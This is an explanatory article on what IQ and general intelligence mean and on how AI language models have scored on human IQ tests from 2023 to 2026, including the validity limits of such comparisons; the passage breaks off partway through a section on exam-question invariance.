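# Will AI systems be more intelligent than people? What IQ comparisons can and cannot show

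## What do IQ and general intelligence mean?

An intelligence quotient, or IQ, is a score that compares a person's test performance with that of a group of other people, on a scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The French psychologists Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon published the first successful intelligence test in 1905 to find children who were struggling at school, and clinicians, schools and employers have used tests derived from it ever since. More recently, people have given IQ tests to artificial intelligence (AI) systems and cited the scores as evidence that machines are, or soon will be, more intelligent than humans. How well the scores support that claim depends on what IQ measures in people and what psychologists mean by general intelligence.

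Most of the AI systems in these comparisons are language models. A language model is a neural network, a program with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Its developers train it on large amounts of text, changing those numbers to improve its predictions. They compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. GSM8K, for example, consists of 8,500 arithmetic word problems. A benchmark result is usually the percentage of correct answers, which, unlike an IQ, has meaning without a comparison group.

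Whether machines will become more intelligent than people is a separate question from whether people will become less intelligent, perhaps because machines do their thinking for them, though the two are often confused. Either could happen without the other. Human test performance rose by about three IQ points a decade over much of the twentieth century, and researchers in several European countries have since found that it levelled off or fell. Comparing an AI system's score with a person's is relevant only to whether machines are more intelligent than people.

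### From raw score to IQ

A raw score, say 31 points on a puzzle test, tells nobody much. To interpret it, the publisher gives the test to a norm group, a sample of people whose results fix what each raw score is worth. Voncken, Albers and Timmerman (2018), in *Improving confidence intervals for normed test scores*, set out the conversion. The raw score becomes a percentile, the share of the norm group that scored lower. The percentile becomes a z score, the number of standard deviations above or below the mean at which that percentile falls on a normal curve. Then

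IQ = 100 + 15z.

Someone who outscores 84% of the norm group has a z of about 1 and so an IQ of 115.

The choice of norm group makes a large difference to a person's score. The Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, now in its fifth edition (WAIS-5), is among the most widely used IQ tests for adults. Its publisher, Pearson, collected the norms in 2023 and 2024 from a sample of 2,020 people (*WAIS-5 “By the numbers”*, 2025) that matches the US census on five demographic variables. The example in Pearson's *WAIS-5 Score Report* (2024) is a 70-year-old woman who scored 31 raw points on Block Design, in which people copy patterns with coloured blocks. Compared with people her own age, she gets a scaled score of 11 (10 is average and the standard deviation is 3), which puts her at the 63rd percentile. Compared with people aged 20 to 34, the same 31 points give her a scaled score of 8, at about the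 25th percentile.

Because the IQ scale follows the normal curve, each score corresponds to a rarity. About 1 person in 44 scores 130 or higher (z = 2), about 1 in 122 scores 136 or higher (z = 2.4), and about 1 in 740 scores 145 or higher (z = 3). Equal steps in IQ are therefore very unequal steps in rarity. They are not equal steps in ability either, because the conversion to IQ keeps only how people ranked on the test and then spaces them along the curve. An IQ of 140 therefore does not mean twice the ability of an IQ of 70. An IQ of 200 would correspond to about 1 person in 76 billion, roughly nine times the number now alive, so no norm group could be large enough to support it.

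### Error and ceilings

The woman in the specimen has an overall IQ of 111, with a standard error of 3 points and a 95% confidence interval of 106 to 116. That interval allows for the unreliability of the test, because the same person would score a little differently on another day. Voncken and colleagues add a source of error that the usual intervals leave out. The norm group is only a sample, and a different 2,020 people would have produced slightly different norms. This matters most at the extremes, because a sample of that size should include about 46 people at 130 or above and only about three at 145 or above, and the WAIS-5 sample is spread over ages 16 to 90. A claim that someone has an IQ of 150 rather than 140 therefore rests on very little data.

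Tests also have ceilings, or maximum scores. Mensa Norway's *IQ Test*, an online test from the Norwegian branch of the high-IQ society, has 35 visual puzzles and reports scores only between 85 and 145. Mensa Norway warns that it is no substitute for a professional test. Somebody who solves all 35 puzzles gets the top score, even if they could have solved much harder ones. Ceilings can also mislead researchers by making a test's correlations with other tests look weaker than they are. In *An Exploratory Comparative Study of the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children*, mathematically gifted participants averaged 16.6 out of 19 on an arithmetic subtest, which left little room for their scores to differ.

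The same thing happens at the bottom of the scale. *Improving IQ measurement in intellectual disabilities using true deviation from population norms* describes a non-verbal reasoning subtest on which every raw score from 0 to 17 converted to the lowest standard score. About 58% of the participants received that score, and the conversion erased any differences between them.

### One factor behind many tests

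Averaging block puzzles, vocabulary and memory for digits into one number would be odd if the three had nothing to do with each other. The case for doing it goes back to 1904, when the English psychologist Charles Spearman, in *General Intelligence*, compared boys at a preparatory school that mainly fed Harrow. He had their rankings in Classics, French, English, mathematics and music, and he tested how well they could tell two nearly identical tones apart. All 15 correlations among these six measures were positive, from 0.40 for pitch and music to 0.83 for Classics and French. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relation, and 1 a perfect one.)

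People who do better than average on one mental test also tend to do better than average on others, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* describes it as one of the most replicated findings in psychology.

Spearman also noticed a regularity in the sizes of the correlations. Classics correlated most strongly with everything else and music rather weakly, and the values fell off in nearly the same order whichever subject he started from. A single common factor would produce exactly that. Give each test a loading, meaning its correlation with the factor. If the factor is all that two tests have in common, the correlation between them is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.95 for Classics, 0.87 for French, 0.80 for English and 0.65 for music do well on Spearman's figures:

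| Pair | Product of loadings | Correlation Spearman observed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classics and French | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Classics and English | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Classics and music | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| French and English | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| French and music | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| English and music | 0.52 | 0.51 |

Four numbers reproduce six correlations to within about 0.03. Factor analysis is a family of methods that do this systematically, using a few underlying dimensions to describe many correlated scores. The dimension that accounts for the largest share of what the tests have in common is called the general factor, or *g*.

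Spearman claimed more than his data supported. His correlations with pitch came from only the 22 boys who took music lessons. A correlation cannot exceed 1, but his corrections for measurement error gave values of 1.01 and 1.04 for the link between intelligence and sensory discrimination, and he averaged these with lower estimates to get a perfect 1.00. Later studies also find the positive manifold, but with weaker correlations. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, report that human cognitive tests correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average and that *g* accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance in test performance. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, puts that share at 40 to 60%. Both papers also look for a similar factor among AI models. In humans, *g* is the largest single dimension of test performance,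 but about half of the variation lies outside it.

### Broad and narrow abilities

Much of the rest falls into clusters. In the 1940s the psychologist Raymond Cattell split general intelligence into fluid ability, for solving unfamiliar problems, and crystallised ability, for using knowledge and skills already acquired. His student John Horn added further abilities to the list. In 1993 John Carroll, after reanalysing a great mass of earlier data, proposed three levels: *g* at the top, a handful of broad abilities beneath it, and many narrow skills such as spelling or induction at the bottom. Psychologists now refer to the combined scheme as Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Ilić and Gignac describe seven of its most studied broad abilities:

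| Broad ability | What it covers | Example of a test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fluid reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | Raven's matrices (find the missing piece of a pattern) |
| Comprehension-knowledge (crystallised ability) | Understanding and communicating what a culture knows | Vocabulary |
| Visual processing | Perceiving and manipulating shapes | Mental rotation |
| Short-term memory | Holding a little information in mind | Repeating a string of digits |
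| Processing speed | Doing simple operations quickly | Judging a briefly shown image |
| Quantitative knowledge | Mathematical symbols and procedures | Arithmetic |
| Reading and writing | Written language | Reading comprehension |

The list of broad abilities is still changing. Ilić and Gignac count about 16, while a 2026 meta-analysis, *Cognitive–Mathematics Relations*, lists 17. *General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics* names the eight that researchers typically use and reports more than 80 narrow abilities. The scheme classifies tests but doesn't explain how people become good at them.

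For an individual, the broad abilities can matter more than the total. Pearson's sample examinee scores 124 on verbal comprehension, 108 on processing speed, 105 on fluid reasoning, 103 on visual-spatial tasks and 97 on working memory. Her IQ of 111 describes none of these well. But her 27-point gap is unusual. Pearson estimates that at most 5% of people at her level score that much higher on verbal comprehension than on working memory.

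Horn and Carroll, two of the theory's three namesakes, disagreed about whether *g* is a real ability. McGrew (2023), who worked with both for years, recounts the disagreement in *Carroll’s Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*. Horn thought *g* was a statistical abstraction that matched no real ability in the brain. Carroll believed in *g* and suspected it had a biological basis, but he conceded in print that it might be "merely a mathematical artifact". Richard Woodcock, a test author, brokered the joint label in 1999 for practical reasons, and both men came to regret how readers interpreted it.

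### Is *g* a cause or a summary?

McGrew distinguishes psychometric *g*, the factor found through statistical analysis, from theoretical *g*, the still unidentified brain mechanism that would produce it. Few researchers dispute the statistics, but they disagree about whether the mechanism exists.

van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, explain the difference with two comparisons. Take readings from a dozen mediocre thermometers in many places, run a factor analysis, and one factor will emerge. That factor is temperature, a real quantity that causes all the readings. An economic index also boils many figures down to one, but the index does not make any company prosper; the companies' fortunes make the index. If *g* resembles temperature, it is at least sensible to ask how much of it a machine has. If it resembles an index, it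 summarises how abilities hang together in people, and someone would have to show that they hang together in the same way in a machine before the number carried over.

The causal reading is appealing because one cause would explain all the correlations. But van der Maas and colleagues point out that after a century of research, there is still no agreement on what that cause is. Candidates have included mental energy, processing speed and working memory. A positive manifold can also arise in at least three other ways, none of which requires a general ability.

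The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed sampling theory in 1916. It holds that any mental test draws on many elementary processes and that any two tests share some of them. Suppose a mind has 100 independent processes of equal weight and each test uses a random 47. Two such tests will share about 22 processes, and their scores will correlate at 22/47, or 0.47, which is the typical correlation between people's scores on different tests. Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck objected that some very narrow tests load highly on *g*, and that brain damage sometimes destroys one specific ability and spares the rest. Van der Maas and colleagues doubt that the evidence for these objections is robust, and they think some sampling is inevitable because nobody seems able to build a test that measures only one thing.

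Process overlap theory, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed in 2016, is a modern version of the same idea. It holds that test items draw on general processes, chiefly the control of attention in working memory, and on processes specific to words, shapes or numbers. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* stresses that no single process is necessary for every item on every test. The theory also treats the general processes as bottlenecks. *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* explains that a person can make up for a weak specific process with another from the same domain, but cannot make up for a weak general one. Poor control of attention will therefore lower results on tests that otherwise look unrelated.

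Mutualism starts from child development. Abilities begin independent and help each other grow, as when a larger vocabulary makes reasoning easier and better reasoning helps a child learn words. The model comes from ecology, where biologists use it for species that benefit one another. Each ability *x* grows towards its own limit *K*, which depends on genes and environment, and gets an extra push from the others. With two abilities and a push of strength *c*, growth stops when

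*x*₁ = *K*₁ + *c x*₂ and *x*₂ = *K*₂ + *c x*₁.

Solving the pair gives *x*₁ = (*K*₁ + *c K*₂)/(1 − *c*²), and the same formula with *K*₁ and *K*₂ swapped gives *x*₂. Each adult ability depends on both limits, so the two abilities correlate even if the limits are unrelated. When unrelated limits have equal variance, the correlation is 2*c*/(1 + *c*²), and a modest *c* of 0.25 gives 0.47 again.

The psychologist Gilles Gignac has argued against mutualism. He says *g* is already stable from the age of three, when mental abilities should have had little time to influence each other. Van der Maas and Kan reply that his main premise is wrong.

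A common cause also yields 0.47 if both tests have a loading of 0.685. Van der Maas and colleagues report that a mutualism model with equal interactions and a one-factor model with equal loadings imply exactly the same covariances, however many tests there are. No quantity of ordinary test scores, collected once from each person, could therefore distinguish those two models. Researchers instead have to study how abilities change as children grow, whether training one ability improves another, and which abilities brain injuries spare. Training one ability often does little to improve another, but mutualism needs only weak links. Van der Maas and colleagues expect the explanation to combine abilities that reinforce each other, tests that overlap, and a few processes, such as working memory, that matter more than the rest.

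## How do AI systems score on human IQ tests?

In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 136 on a set of unpublished puzzles in the style of a human IQ test. Little more than two years earlier, the leading models had failed puzzles of this kind. Nearly all the recent scores come from one website, Tracking AI, which uses only pattern puzzles. Researchers have also given models parts of the much broader Wechsler scale, though the best-known results date from 2023 and 2024. A newer site, AI IQ, publishes IQ figures for models without giving them an IQ test.

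### Wechsler tests of chatbots

In March 2023 Eka Roivainen, a psychologist at Oulu University Hospital in Finland, tested OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT with the third edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale. The test has six verbal and five non-verbal subtests. ChatGPT could not see or handle the non-verbal materials, so it took the five verbal subtests that work in writing: Vocabulary, Similarities, Comprehension, Information and Arithmetic. Roivainen describes the session in the Scientific American article *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here's What I Discovered*.

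Roivainen pasted the test questions into ChatGPT and scored its answers by the manual. On the Vocabulary subtest, a loose answer, such as pointing to a phone to explain "gadget", earns one point, and a precise one, such as "a small tool for a particular job", earns two. This scoring suited ChatGPT's long, detailed answers. ChatGPT also got the maximum score on the Similarities and Information subtests and solved every arithmetic problem. Roivainen estimated its verbal IQ at 155.

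ChatGPT's score of 155 is imprecise. Only about 1 person in 8,000 scores 155 or higher, so the test's norm group of 2,450 people probably included nobody at that level. The score shows only that ChatGPT was at or near the top of what these subtests can measure.

The same chatbot failed a trivial riddle. When Roivainen asked for the first name of the father of Sebastian's children, ChatGPT replied that it lacked the context to know which Sebastian he meant. He concluded that IQ tests alone miss some aspects of intelligence. Both the score and the failure come from a model that is now several generations old.

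Roivainen left out the sixth verbal subtest, Digit Span, in which people repeat strings of digits, because he believed a chatbot had nothing like the short-term memory it measures. In *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI* (2024), a Google-led team, Galatzer-Levy and colleagues, gave several models tasks from the scale's fourth edition. The models scored very high on verbal comprehension and also on working memory, where Roivainen had expected them to struggle. They did very badly on perceptual reasoning, which uses picture problems.

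### How Tracking AI tests models

Maxim Lott created the site Tracking AI to monitor political bias in chatbots, and it quizzes them every day. He began IQ testing with Mensa Norway's public online test, which has 35 puzzles that get steadily harder. Each puzzle shows a grid of nine boxes with one empty, and the test-taker picks the missing shape from six options. Each correct answer earns one point, and there is no penalty for wrong answers. People have 25 minutes to complete the test.

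Lott first showed the models the pictures, and all of them failed. But GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, sometimes reasoned correctly and still chose the wrong shape because it had misread the image. To find out how much of the failure came from misreading the images, Lott described all 35 puzzles in words, in enough detail that a blind person could in principle reconstruct them. *AIs ranked by IQ* (2024) reports the results. GPT-4 averaged 13 correct answers over two attempts, which gave it an IQ of 85, the lowest score Mensa Norway awards. Anthropic's Claude 3 was the first model to score above 100.

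Many models scored below 85, so Lott extended the scale downwards by assuming that each puzzle is still worth three IQ points, as it is near the bottom of Mensa Norway's range. Someone who guesses among the six options will get about 5.8 of the 35 puzzles right, 7.2 fewer than GPT-4, which scored 85. At three points per puzzle, that gives a guesser an IQ of 63.5. A model that scores in the low 60s has therefore done no better than guessing, and has shown only that it can follow the instruction to pick a letter.

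The public test's puzzles are online, so they could be in a model's training data. This weakness became more pressing in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. The Deep Dive's *OpenAI’s Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test* reports that o1 solved 25 of the 35 puzzles, for an IQ of about 120. Lott then wrote a second set of puzzles and kept them off the internet. o1 still beat the other models by a wide margin on the new puzzles, and Tracking AI has since published separate scores for the public and offline tests.

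It is less clear how Lott converts the number of correct answers on the offline test into an IQ. CryptoSlate's *OpenAI's o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*, from April 2025, says that Tracking AI doesn't explain its prompts or score conversion well enough for anyone to reproduce the results. Some readers of Lott's publication, Maximum Truth, have apparently taken the test too. A commenter in *IQ Tests Results for AI* (2025), a discussion on the technology forum Hacker News, quotes Lott as putting the median reader's score at 104. But readers who volunteer for an IQ quiz are not a norm group, the representative sample needed to convert raw scores into IQs.

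A model can answer the same puzzle differently on different days, so Tracking AI reports the average of its seven most recent attempts. CryptoSlate notes that the site gives no standard deviation or confidence interval, but a rough estimate is possible for the public test. If a model averages 30 correct answers and its answers are independent, the standard deviation is at most about two answers, or six IQ points, for a single attempt and a little over two points for an average of seven. Small differences in the rankings therefore mean very little. For example, o3 scored 136 in April 2025 and, according to Voronoi's *Comparing the IQ of AI Models* (2025), 135 in June. Averaging also doesn't change the fact that every attempt uses the same few dozen puzzles.

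### Scores from 2024 to 2026

CryptoSlate reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 136 on the public test and 116 on the offline test in April 2025. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 95 on the public test and 64 offline, which would be no better than guessing on the public test's scale. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 106 and 97. The models may have scored higher on the public test because they had already seen its puzzles, or because the offline test is harder.

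Mensa Norway awards no score above 145, but AI scores on the public test soon passed that limit. Analytics Vidhya's *IQ of AI* lists GPT-5.2 Pro at 147 in December 2025, and CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test* reports the newer model's score in April 2026. The most likely explanation is that Tracking AI extends the scale upwards as well as downwards. At three points per puzzle, 35 correct answers would come to 151. If so, GPT-5.4 Pro was missing about one puzzle for every three times it took the test, and the test had almost no room left to measure improvement in the best models.

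AI systems had not yet reached the maximum score on the offline test. *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026), an article from the Taiwanese news site ETtoday, reports that two versions of GPT-5.6, Sol and Terra, scored 136 in July 2026 and were the first models to exceed 130. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 130. Claude Opus 4.8 and a third version of GPT-5.6, Luna Max, scored between about 117 and 123.

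| Date | Model | Public test | Offline test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2024 | GPT-4 | 85 | not yet written |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 | just above 100 | not yet written |
| September 2024 | o1 | about 120 | |
| April 2025 | o3 | 136 | 116 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 147 | |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 150 | |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | | 130 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra | | 136 |

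OpenAI and Anthropic have since released GPT-6, GPT-6.2 and Claude Fable 5.2, so the July scores do not cover the strongest models of late 2026.

### Puzzles in words and puzzles in pictures

Most of the high scores before 2026 came from models that read a description of each puzzle instead of seeing it. Tracking AI tests some models this way and shows others only the image. The description can make a puzzle much easier. A Hacker News commenter pointed to a puzzle made of clock faces, which the written version gives as times such as 1:30. A person looking at the picture has to recognise the shapes as clocks and then read them, which the commenter estimated was about half the problem.

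For a while, models scored much higher when the questions were described in text than when they were shown as images. In April 2025, o1 Pro, a more powerful version of o1, scored 122 on the public test from descriptions and 86 from images. On the offline test, it scored 107 from descriptions and 97 from images. In Voronoi's ranking of 24 models that June, the top ten were all text versions.

A year later, the gap had nearly closed among the top models. Pulse's *The Smartest AI Models of 2026* (2026) lists the vision version of GPT-5.4 Pro at 145 on the public test in April 2026, five points below the 150 that CryptoSlate reported for GPT-5.4 Pro that month. On the offline test in July, the vision versions of GPT-5.6 matched the text versions at 136. These models could evidently read the puzzles from images, which GPT-4 could not. The very low perceptual scores that the Google-led team found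 in 2024 are therefore out of date, at least for matrix puzzles. The Wechsler scale also includes other picture tasks that Tracking AI does not use.

### IQ figures without an IQ test

The site AI IQ takes a different approach. Ryan Shea, an engineer and investor who co-founded the blockchain platform Stacks, built it to place more than 50 language models on a human IQ curve. VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here* (2026) describes the method. Shea starts from the models' results on 12 existing benchmarks, which he sorts into four groups:

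| Dimension | Benchmarks |
| --- | --- |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 (pattern puzzles) |
| Mathematics | FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, FrontierMath Tier 4, AIME, ProofBench |
| Programming | Terminal-Bench 2.0, SWE-Bench Verified, SciCode |
| Academic knowledge and reasoning | Humanity's Last Exam, CritPt, GPQA Diamond |

A curve for each benchmark converts the model's score into an implied IQ. The site then combines these into a figure for each dimension and takes the plain average:

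IQ = ¼ (IQ_abstract + IQ_maths + IQ_programming + IQ_academic).

A model's score on AI IQ depends mostly on the curves, which Shea set by hand. A score of 130 on a Wechsler test means that a person outscored about 98% of the norm group, whereas on AI IQ it means that a model's benchmark results, on average, match what Shea judged to be worth 130. He did not base those values on how a sample of the general population performed on the 12 benchmarks. As a precaution, he gave lower ceilings to benchmarks that are easy or that models may have seen in training, so a perfect result on them cannot raise the total much. A model also needs results in at least two of the four dimensions, and the formula lowers its score for any that are missing.

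In mid-May 2026, GPT-5.5 led with about 136, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 at about 132, and GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at about 131. The best Chinese models scored between 112 and 118. Coincidentally, o3 also scored 136 on Mensa Norway's puzzles, as did GPT-5.6 on Lott's offline set. These are three different measurements, and headlines that report an AI system's IQ as 136 seldom make clear which one was used.

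Shea also publishes an "EQ" score, for emotional intelligence, which shows how much his scores depend on his judgement. Half of it comes from EQ-Bench 3, a benchmark on which Anthropic's model Claude marks the answers. Because Claude might favour Anthropic's models, Shea subtracts 200 points from each of their EQ-Bench ratings before converting them. Some correction is reasonable, but a different round number would have changed the ranking. Claude Opus 4.7 came first even after the deduction.

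Users liked having one number in place of a dozen leaderboards. Critics complained that it hides how uneven the models are, and it does, since dimension scores of 150, 150, 120 and 100 have the same average as four scores of 130. One commentator pointed out that GPT-5.5 still failed about half the time on ClockBench, a test of reading clocks. Others asked how Shea had arrived at his curves. VentureBeat found that the site shows the curves' shapes but not the raw data or exact formulas, so outsiders cannot check the conversion.

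### How fast the scores have risen

On AI IQ, the best score rose from about 75 for GPT-4 Turbo in October 2023 to about 135 in early 2026. The models did improve on the underlying benchmarks, but the size of the gain in IQ points depends on the curves used to convert benchmark scores to IQ, which someone else could have drawn steeper or flatter.

Tracking AI's scores are a better guide to the pace because the models answer actual test puzzles. In *IQ Progression of Large Language Models*, Jaš and Gams fitted straight lines to the site's best score for each month from May 2024 to September 2025. Their lines show the public score rising from about 80 to about 140 and the offline score from about 70 to about 125. The public line probably starts too low and so overstates the pace, since Claude 3 had already passed 100 two months before the line begins.

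Their forecasts projected scores of 160 by May 2026 and 170 by September on the public test, but its 35 puzzles cannot produce scores that high, even on the extended scale. For the offline test, they projected 140 by June 2026, slightly above the 136 that GPT-5.6 reached in July. After testing o1, Lott had predicted that models would start to break 140 in 2026. GPT-5.2 Pro did so on the public test a little early, in December 2025, but no model had done so on the offline test by July 2026.

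The best offline score rose 20 points in the 15 months between o3 and GPT-5.6. In a human population, about 1 person in 7 reaches the lower score and about 1 in 122 reaches the higher one. Among other companies' models, Claude Fable 5 also beat o3's offline score by a wide margin, and xAI's Grok-4.20 Expert Mode and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 145 and 141 on the public test in April 2026. Repeated gains by several developers, on puzzles that Lott has kept private, are much harder to attribute to chance or leaked answers than a single surprising result would be. However, these gains are on pattern puzzles, which mainly test fluid reasoning in people, and neither of Lott's tests has a section on vocabulary, memory or processing speed.

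## Does an IQ score mean the same for a machine as for a person?

Psychologists give people matrix puzzles because the results help predict how they will do at other things. An IQ of 136 from a few dozen puzzles is therefore a claim about many abilities that the puzzles do not test, and the evidence supporting that claim comes from people. Whether that evidence extends to machines is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. A test can be valid for one population and not for another. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) gives the example of a dog, which would score nothing on a written intelligence test because it cannot read, although dogs clearly have some intelligence.

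### What a matrix test stands for in people

People who are good at matrix puzzles tend to have large vocabularies, although the two tasks look nothing alike. *Towards the Validation of Executive Functioning Assessments* reports a correlation of 0.73 between Raven's matrices and a vocabulary test in a clinical sample. Even at a more typical correlation of 0.5, people who score two standard deviations above the mean on the puzzles will average one standard deviation above the mean on vocabulary. A short test of one skill can indicate a broad ability because many skills are correlated in people.

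Burden argues that these correlations probably depend on the similar brains and shared evolutionary history of the people who take the tests. A system could solve every Raven's puzzle and be unable to do anything else, in which case its perfect score would not be evidence of fluid intelligence.

In 2003, a program of about 960 lines scored above 100 on some IQ tests. *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) describes the program, which began as a third-year undergraduate project. It checked number series for a few common rules (7, 10, 13, 16 goes up by threes) and completed words with the help of a list of 25,143 words. On every other kind of question, it got the score expected from random guessing. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) notes that an examiner can assume a person is not a collection of algorithms written to answer IQ questions, but this assumption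 is false for such a program.

Unlike such a program, today's language models can also write software and summarise a contract, so the question is whether their abilities correlate as human abilities do. Early models' abilities did not. ChatGPT's estimated verbal IQ was 155, but a year later GPT-4 scored only 85 on Mensa Norway's matrix puzzles, even when given written descriptions of them. If verbal and matrix scores correlate at 0.5 in people, a person with a verbal IQ of 155 has an expected matrix score of about 128, and only about 1 in 2,000 such people would score 85 or lower. Both AI scores are rough, and newer models have caught up on the puzzles, but using the human correlation to predict GPT-4's matrix score from ChatGPT's verbal IQ would have given a result more than 40 points too high.

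### How test makers choose questions

The way test makers select questions adds to the problem. In *Stop Judging AI Using Human Exams*, a post on the blog of Communications of the ACM magazine, Roschelle explains that they use item response theory, a family of statistical models that relate each answer to the test-taker's ability. They try out candidate questions on a sample of people and keep those that separate stronger from weaker test-takers. Since the sample contains no AI systems, the questions they keep may not measure the same thing in a machine.

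This process also removes questions that nearly everybody can answer, because a question that 99% of people get right hardly separates anyone. As Dowe and Hernández-Orallo point out, ordinary IQ tests leave out important parts of intelligence that almost all humans share. The riddle about the father of Sebastian's children, which ChatGPT failed, would be useless in an IQ test for adults. Leaving it out does no harm when the test-taker is a person, because the examiner can assume that a person would solve it. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) makes the more general point that the tests measure how much human intelligence a person has, on the assumption that the person's intelligence is human.

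Tracking AI's results suggest that questions in the style of a human test can separate better AI models from worse ones, though Roschelle expected human exams to do little of this. On the offline puzzles, o3 scored far above the older GPT-4o. These results don't show whether the ability that separates models is the same one that separates people.

### Equal scores, unequal abilities

Psychometricians, who study psychological measurement, make this question precise with a one-factor model. For each item on a test,

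*x* = intercept + loading × ability + error.

Here *x* is the score on the item, which can be a single question or a whole subtest. The intercept is the expected score when ability is zero, where zero usually means average ability. The loading is how many points the score rises for each unit of ability. If score and ability are both in standard deviations, the loading is the correlation between them, as it was for Spearman's school subjects. The error covers luck and anything specific to the item.

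A test has measurement invariance across two populations if each item has the same intercept and the same loading in both. Without invariance, the same total score can mean different things in the two populations.

Suppose a reasoning test has two halves, each scored out of 20, and that ability is in standard deviations from the human average. In people, each half follows *x* = 10 + 3 × ability + error. In a certain family of AI models, it follows *x* = 14 + 1 × ability + error. The models start higher because they have seen many similar puzzles, and their scores depend less on ability because familiar tricks solve most of the items. A person and a model both score 13 on each half. Suppose also that results on some new task equal 50 + 10 × ability for both. Ignoring error, the predictions are:

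| | Person | AI model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total score | 26 | 26 |
| Ability | (13 − 10)/3 = +1 | (13 − 14)/1 = −1 |
| Predicted result on the new task | 60 | 40 |

The person's ability corresponds to an IQ of 115 and the model's to an IQ of 85. Somebody who applied the human equation to the model would predict 60, which is 20 points too high.

The human equation can also underestimate models. If they lost points because they misread the pictures, as GPT-4 did, their intercept would be too low. A lack of invariance therefore makes the scores inconclusive, but it isn't evidence that machines are less intelligent than their scores suggest.

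A weaker condition, metric invariance, requires only equal loadings. A three-point gain would then mean the same gain in ability for models as for people, although equal scores would still not mean equal ability. Anyone who reads the 20-point rise from o3 to GPT-5.6 as a human-sized gain in reasoning has to assume at least metric invariance.

### The case against human tests

In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) call on researchers to stop evaluating AI with human tests and develop tests specifically for AI. They compare current practice to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The robot has no pulse, so any number the monitor displays, including zero, would not mean what it means for a person.

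Sühr and colleagues think two things can go wrong when a language model takes a human test. The items may relate to the trait differently than they do in people, as in the example above. Or the trait, which psychologists worked out from human behaviour, may not exist in the machine in any recognisable form. Sühr and colleagues object to researchers reporting the scores as measurements of human traits without checking, but they do not claim to know that models lack intelligence or personality.

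Sühr and colleagues checked whether a personality questionnaire measures the same traits in a language model as in people. One item, which is supposed to measure open-mindedness, describes the respondent as inventive and good at finding clever ways to do things. In a sample of 470 people, the item's loading on open-mindedness was 0.60, so the trait accounted for 0.60², or 36%, of the variation in the answers. When the researchers gave the questionnaire to a 2023 version of GPT-4 a hundred times, the loading was 0.25, so the trait accounted for about 6% of the variation. The item did not load strongly on any of the other four personality traits either.

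This evidence is weaker than it appears, because a hundred runs of one model differ only through random variation in its output. That is more like questioning one person a hundred times than questioning a hundred people. Sühr and colleagues concede that treating a model as a population is disputable. They also had to drop 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4 gave the same answer every time. Personality questionnaires also have problems that IQ tests do not. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarises earlier work in which language models tended to agree both with a statement and with its opposite. This habit cannot raise the score on a matrix puzzle, which has one right answer.

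Sühr and colleagues are more persuasive about the obstacles to a better test. Researchers have not settled whether a model is one individual or a population, since it can answer as many different characters. They also don't know what a representative sample of models would look like. One public leaderboard listed about 4,500, but many were variants of a few originals. Models change so quickly that any population may be hard to define. It is also unclear which traits are worth measuring, since some human traits, such as anxiety, may be meaningless for a machine. Researchers have yet to make full use of their ability, which psychologists lack, to change a model's training, or just the order of the answer options, and run the same test again.

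### Invariance on exam questions

More relevant evidence comes from exams with right and wrong answers. In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues applied a method test makers normally use to find questions that are unfair to a group of people. It compares test-takers from two groups who did equally well on the rest of the test. If one group is still more likely to get a question right, the question works differently for the two groups.

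The researchers had answers from 931 students to a 22-question chemistry test and from more than 4,800 people to the 40-question quantitative section of a university entrance exam. Six chatbots, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, took each test 20 times. The more reliable of two statistical methods flagged 10 of the 22 chemistry questions and 10 of the 40 on the entrance exam. To see how often this would happen by chance, the researchers replaced the chatbots with random groups of people and repeated the analysis 50 times. The method then flagged no questions on the entrance exam. It was mostly stable on the chemistry test, but one of the ten flagged questions proved unreliable.

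The chemistry results show how similar totals can hide different abilities:

| Chemistry question | Students correct | Chatbots correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 92% | 48% |
| 15 | 78% | 37% |
| 16 | 43% | 92% |
| 17 | 48% | 98% |
| 22 | 66% | 24% |
| Average of all 22 | 71% | 76% |

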